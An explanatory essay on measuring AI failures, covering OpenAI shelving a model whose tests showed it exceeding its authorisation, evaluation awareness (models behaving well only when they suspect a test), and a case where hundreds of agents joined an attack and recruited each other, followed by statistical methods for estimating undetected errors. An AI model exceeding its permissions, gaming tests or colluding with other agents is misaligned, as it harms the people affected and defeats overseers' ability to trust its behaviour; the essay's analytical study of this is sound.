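In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In the company's own tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Here the tests found the problem before any customer could use the model. Evaluation awareness is less of a worry when a model fails a test than when it passes one, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested would have passed. The failure therefore gave OpenAI good reason to act.

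Outsiders learn less from the decision. They know OpenAI found this fault, but not how many its tests have missed in models it released. They also can't find out what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done in public use, because OpenAI didn't release it as planned.

### Counting failures, including the silent ones

Incident reports usually give the number of failures but not the number of questions asked, so they can prove that a failure is possible without showing how common it is. Fifty reported false answers from the county's assistant would be one reported failure in 1,000 if engineers had asked it 50,000 questions, but one in a million if they had asked 50 million.

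The failure rate in the Hugging Face case is hard to interpret, even though the number of agents is roughly known. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 that joined the attack were at most a few per cent of them. But of the 533 that were active on the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90% joined. The agents also recruited one another, so their failures were not independent, and a test that kept every agent isolated would not have predicted either figure.

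Reports also leave out every failure that nobody noticed. The county can estimate how many failures were missed if it has two separate ways of finding false answers. Suppose engineers report 40 false answers, inspectors find 30 by checking the assistant's records, and 10 are on both lists. The inspectors found a quarter of the answers the engineers reported. If they also found a quarter of all the false answers, there are 120 in total, and because the two lists contain 60 different answers, another 60 are undiscovered.

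This estimate will be too low if engineers and inspectors tend to notice the same obvious mistakes. It also can't count mistakes that neither group can recognise. For example, if the assistant is wrong about a hidden flaw in the steel, neither list will include that answer until a bridge fails.

The county has to check answers that nobody has questioned to find such mistakes. It could load-test 300 bridges chosen at random from those the assistant has called safe. If every bridge passed, the rule of three would put the share of false assurances below about 1%. But the result would show only that the bridges can carry the load today.
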